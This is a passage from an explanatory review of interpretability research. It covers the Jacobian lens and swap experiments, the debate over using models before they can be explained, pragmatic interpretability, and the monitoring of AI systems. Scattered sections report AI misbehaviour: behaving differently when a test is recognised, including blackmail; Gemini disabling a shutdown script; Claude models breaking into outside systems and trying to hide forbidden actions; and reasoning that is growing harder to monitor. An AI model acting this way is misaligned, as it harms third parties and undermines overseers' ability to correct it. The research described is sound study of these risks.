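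To test whether a model uses such a word, they exchange it for another. Let $V$ contain the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They compute the activation's two coordinates along these vectors, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, swap them, and write them back:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two numbers. An activation with coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything unrelated to these two vectors stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

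Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps gave the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6" directly. If the animal swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

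### A Spanish passage with French answers

Gurnee and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, followed by different tasks. While the model processed the task, they swapped the lens vector for the passage's language with another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
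| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts it) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model was answering a question or continuing the passage. Only the swap shows that the model used this representation to answer questions about the language and a different one to write in it. *J-Space*, an explainer on the research, describes these as two routes for using the same fact.

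Other information appears in the lens only when the model is asked for it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model did this, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

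### Less than a tenth of the activation

Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few lens vectors the J-space. About 25 of these vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

The J-space part of a model's activations has a large effect on multi-step answers. The researchers built separate vectors for unstated middle steps, such as China, by averaging activations over prompts that implied them. They then split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which held 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but stopped it from changing the J-space in later layers, the rate fell to 6%.

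They next removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step to nearly zero. In a wider set of 14 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether sentences were grammatical and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But it fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

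The model's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think writing the steps down reduces the need to hold them internally. This would also explain why written reasoning can be informative about how a model solves hard problems, even though Haiku's explanation of a simple sum was not informative.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a failed swap has two possible explanations. In a test of whether one vector works across different questions, swaps gave the predicted answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the same way as other concepts but along directions that the lens gets wrong.

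The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

### A replication with mixed results

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda reports that he and two junior researchers repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used only 25 prompts to compute the lens. He considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results varied:

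| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Intermediate steps in another language | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelt words | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Changing which item the model names | Weak effect in the right direction |
| Questions with an unstated middle step | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
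| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The failures may come from mistakes in the experiments or from Qwen being a weaker model, as Nanda suggests. The result for questions with a middle step is harder to interpret. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus something for "capital city", then swapping "France" changes the answer directly, even if the model didn't take two steps. Nanda thinks this may have happened with Qwen, because the questions it could answer were easy. In Claude, the earlier effect of the middle step counts against this explanation.

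Nanda expects the lens to help auditors form hypotheses about strange behaviour. When Claude read a set of fake search results, the lens listed words such as "injection", and he was impressed because that explanation had not occurred to him. But he expects many false positives, both from errors in the lens and from people reading too much into its words. He would not be surprised if it contributed nothing to a given investigation. He therefore treats its output as hypotheses to be confirmed by other methods.

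Some of the noise arises because the original lens gives every position in the 1,000 prompts the same weight, including positions where the sensitivities are very erratic. In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and learns how much weight to give them. In practice, it mostly discards clusters that produce poor readings. The J++ lens also borrows from the R-lens, which computes the sensitivities with RelP, the method that had helped to shrink neuron circuits. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, using RelP gives cleaner readings in early layers. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens or the R-lens.

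A more accurate lens would still leave out most of the mechanism. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model computes from finding the algorithm that computes them, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. The lens can show "spider" at one layer and "8" at a later one, and a swap can show that "8" depends on "spider", but the lens does not show which heads and neurons look up the number of legs.

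He reports one possible exception. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, as if the model had begun a procedure for interpreting them. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when Nanda's team steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. However, removing the tokens' directions had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary because steering may simply have damaged the model.

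## The dispute over whether use should wait for explanation, 2017–2026

Companies were selling language models long before auditors had tools like the Jacobian lens, and nobody can yet explain in full how the models work. In 2017, researchers were already arguing about whether it was acceptable to use systems they couldn't fully explain. That December, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a prize at machine learning's largest conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said the field had become alchemy.

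### Alchemy

Rahimi meant the comparison to alchemy partly as praise. Alchemists learned to make dyes, glass and medicines, although they also believed they could turn cheap metals into gold. He thought this sort of knowledge was good enough for a photo-sharing app but too weak for systems that affect health care or public debate.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through a network and speeds up training. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from drifting while the earlier layers changed, but Rahimi complained that nobody had shown this. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested the explanation by adding noise after the rescaling, so that the inputs drifted even more than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained better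 than that network, which suggested that the technique worked but the inventors' explanation was probably wrong.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days that Rahimi was wrong. He argued that working devices have usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought it was dangerous to criticise a method because theory did not yet explain it. In his view, that attitude had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

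LeCun is right about the history, and most of the medical cases fit it too. But Rahimi was asking how much should depend on a method before it is explained, and the order of past discoveries doesn't settle that. He asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, not a finished theory, and the test of batch normalisation was a simple experiment.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the problem a name in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019). People who use something before they can explain it take on "intellectual debt", which later research may or may not pay off. Aspirin is one of his examples. A single debt of this kind may do little harm, because doctors can test the drug. The trouble comes when many unexplained things interact. If nobody knows how any of $n$ drugs works, the only way to find the dangerous combinations is to try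 them, and the number of combinations of two or more drugs is

$$2^n - n - 1$$

For 20 drugs, that is 1,048,555. Someone who knew the mechanisms could predict many of the bad combinations in advance.

Zittrain expected automated systems to interact in similar ways, and described a case from 2011 in which two Amazon booksellers used programs to price a textbook about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times the competitor's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.2706 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and would have had to buy it. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and at one point a copy cost more than 23 million dollars. Explaining each program separately would not have prevented this, because both formulas were already easy to understand and the problem came from their interaction.

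In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, a tested record of accurate results can matter more than an explanation. Doctors, he noted, have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies patients' moods. Insisting on explainable systems could harm patients if those systems make more mistakes than unexplained ones.

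This is a strong argument for a system with one narrow job, as long as the tests resemble the job, but often they don't. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built networks that seemed to diagnose the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. Biecek and colleagues recount that these networks were often detecting quirks of particular hospitals, such as medical devices visible in the picture. Testing the networks on X-rays from other hospitals could have exposed the problem, and so could checking which parts of the picture they relied on.

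### "MRI for AI"

A chatbot is much harder to test in this way because people use it for almost anything. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He expected such systems as early as 2026 or 2027.

Amodei's main reason was that behavioural tests are least reliable for the failures that worried him most. He compared checking a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you wouldn't rely on it. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem because the only way to find one is to try it. He wanted the equivalent of a medical scan, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, which developers would treat before scanning again. He bet that this would exist within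 five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

Amodei did not propose that people stop using models until then. He wanted more research, and laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on chips, so that democracies could spend part of their lead on interpretability. He thought it was too early to mandate scans, because nobody could say what the law should require.

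A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers could ever build such a scan from neurons and circuits. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the air, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's parameters fill terabytes, but a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model would not need to be so large. Any shorter account also has to omit something, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, where safety failures often occur.

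The argument about length is convincing against a complete account of a model but weaker against an account of one behaviour, since about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison with weather doesn't quite support the conclusion either. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their programs solve equations for how air and heat move, which is a mechanism at a coarser level.

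Hendrycks and Hiscott make a good point about unusual cases. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b lost much of its control over the verb when researchers added a single adverb. But representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, has the same weakness. It works with directions spread across many neurons, and steering vectors that work on average can still push individual samples the wrong way.

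Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought the field had a poor record. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT whose most activating sentences followed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another set of texts. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. The components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent". That is now too harsh, since Anthropic's auditors have used descriptions of activations to find faulty training data. But those descriptions do not trace neurons or circuits, so this doesn't vindicate the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticized.

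### Simple methods first

By the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, one of the best known in the field, had given up the ambitious version of its programme. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. The team explained the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that December.

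The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem on a current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress. They first try the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering, and develop a new method only when these fail. Exploring without a task is fine for a limited time, ideally about two weeks.

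The team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was a large part of the reason. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately an SAE with a given number of features reconstructed activations. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned much more by testing SAEs on practical tasks, and the SAEs did badly on several of them.

The team's leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, a suspiciously good result. The model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no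 better. Nanda (2025) also used this case in a talk from the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The experiment shows convincingly that the 0% was unreliable, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is 8%. The vector only partly removed the test awareness, so the rate could be higher. Steering also has side effects, which may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. It also reports that several vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which vector is used.

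Another investigation studied a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the shutdown absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

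### Newton, Darwin and the two-week limit

Google DeepMind calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" but wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. Some researchers think that standard would end such work.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He thinks people who plan for impact within ten years avoid the open-ended curiosity that leads to important discoveries. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks small improvements could be enough should favour them.

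*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that DeepMind's rules make work on a model's internals compete with methods that take less effort. It argues that the projects that survive will be those that beat a simple baseline, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. The essay also criticises Anthropic's natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

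The history of scurvy supports both sides. No sensible plan for treating scurvy would have included studying adrenal glands, where Albert Szent-Györgyi found vitamin C. But people could recognise it as the cure only because they already had a practical test in guinea pigs. Google DeepMind's rules similarly let researchers follow their curiosity and require a task only to check what they find. The weak point is the two-week time limit, which can lead researchers to drop slow ideas as well as bad ones.

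The best reason to keep full explanation as a long-term aim is that tests cover only the conditions someone thought of. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI learned this from users after the release. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the example doesn't show that they would have caught the problem. But with a good enough account of what the training had changed, OpenAI could have found the problem before the release without anyone having to think of the right test.

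Researchers still disagree about whether such an account is possible. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles, including that models compensate for disabled parts and that SAEs have persistent errors. Cammarata argued the following year that neurons are easier to read than people had thought, and that AI agents can now run experiments on them at scale. Most people in the field had not moved to practical work when DeepMind's team did. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30–60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Its *Reverse engineering* page put the number working on reverse engineering at 100–200.

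### Less to read in the written reasoning

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now puts more effort into work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of past bad behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

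Google DeepMind had changed course largely because ambitious methods gave disappointing results and simple ones worked. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with demand, since Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the public wants to know why. To explain this behavior, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

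He also expects the simplest method, reading a model's written reasoning, to get worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write in it. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing, and some changes of architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI admits that both measures are imperfect, and neither shows that a model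 is hiding anything. Still, the results suggest that monitoring will become harder as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute came to a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before release.

If this continues, researchers who follow DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method will end up using different methods. The shutdown investigation needed only Gemini's written reasoning, but answering the same question about a model that writes down less of its reasoning might require probes or a lens.

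### How far the comparison with medicine goes

London's central claim applies to AI as well as to drugs. You can measure whether a probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks without knowing how Gemini represents an attack, just as Lind could compare lemons with vinegar as treatments for scurvy without knowing how either worked. Biecek and colleagues add that understanding a disease deeply does not automatically produce a treatment. Likewise, researchers could explain in detail how GPT-2 picks "Mary" over "John" without knowing how to make any chatbot safer.

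Unlike language models, drugs stay the same. The aspirin that Bayer sold in 1899 is the same molecule that people take today, and human bodies have hardly changed, so doctors could build on a century of experience with it. AI companies replace their models within months, so a test of the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one, just as the navy's experience with lemons was only indirect evidence about limes. According to Biecek and colleagues, interest in a model drops sharply once another beats it, even while many people still use it.

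One reason to want more explanation may be that some findings stay useful as models change. Biecek and colleagues point out that the induction heads found in older models still help people understand newer ones, while the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 have become useless. But not every mechanism lasts, and in pythia-1b the head that carried whether the subject was singular or plural changed during a single training run.

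Rare failures are also harder to deal with. If a model fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a failure occurs with probability $p$, you need about $3/p$ tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. The trial that exposed the dangerous heart drugs needed only about 1,500 patients because the drugs killed roughly one patient in twenty. Detecting a failure that happens once in a million answers would take about three million tests. Such a rare failure would still matter, because ChatGPT alone answers more than 2.5 billion queries a day and would fail about 2,500 times daily at that rate.

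The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. People search for jailbreaks, whereas patients do not go looking for the rare side effects that doctors notice only after a drug is approved. Other failures occur only in circumstances that nobody planned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

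Patients can behave differently in a trial too. Doctors therefore give the comparison group a placebo that looks like the drug, so that patients cannot tell which they are taking. Developers would like tests that a model cannot tell from real use, but these are hard to build. Subtracting a vector for test awareness is a crude substitute, because steering also changes other behaviour.

In some ways, models are much easier to study than patients. Researchers can record every activation and repeat a run with one component changed, as in activation patching. Companies can also review what their models did. Anthropic found three of the four break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, then realised it had missed some transcripts and found the fourth among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This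 turned up the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

These advantages have limits. Only Anthropic can record Claude's activations, and only Google can record Gemini's, so outsiders must trust the companies' findings or repeat the work on other models. An agent that acts on the real internet also makes changes that researchers cannot undo. A search for signs of internet access can miss misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

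### What would count as progress

An explanation is worth more if it predicts something nobody has seen yet. Google DeepMind gives the example that if a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone can check. The researchers' explanation in the shutdown investigation passed a similar test, since they used it to choose which sentence to add to the prompt. Such predictions are most convincing when researchers write them down before the experiment and include cases unlike those that suggested the explanation. The search for the carried digit in sums shows why new cases matter, since its result failed on new problems.

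Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the work. Nanda's mixed results with the Jacobian lens on Qwen were more informative than another success on Claude would have been, because they showed which findings might not carry over. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained natural language autoencoders for popular open models, so others can now measure how often the descriptions are wrong.

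A new method should also outperform simpler ones. Natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines when AI agents used them to audit a deliberately misaligned model. Sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes at detecting harmful requests, and steering did worse than prompting. These rankings can change with new models. A method that does worse than reading a model's written reasoning today could do better on the next model if that model writes down less of its reasoning, so researchers have to repeat the comparison.
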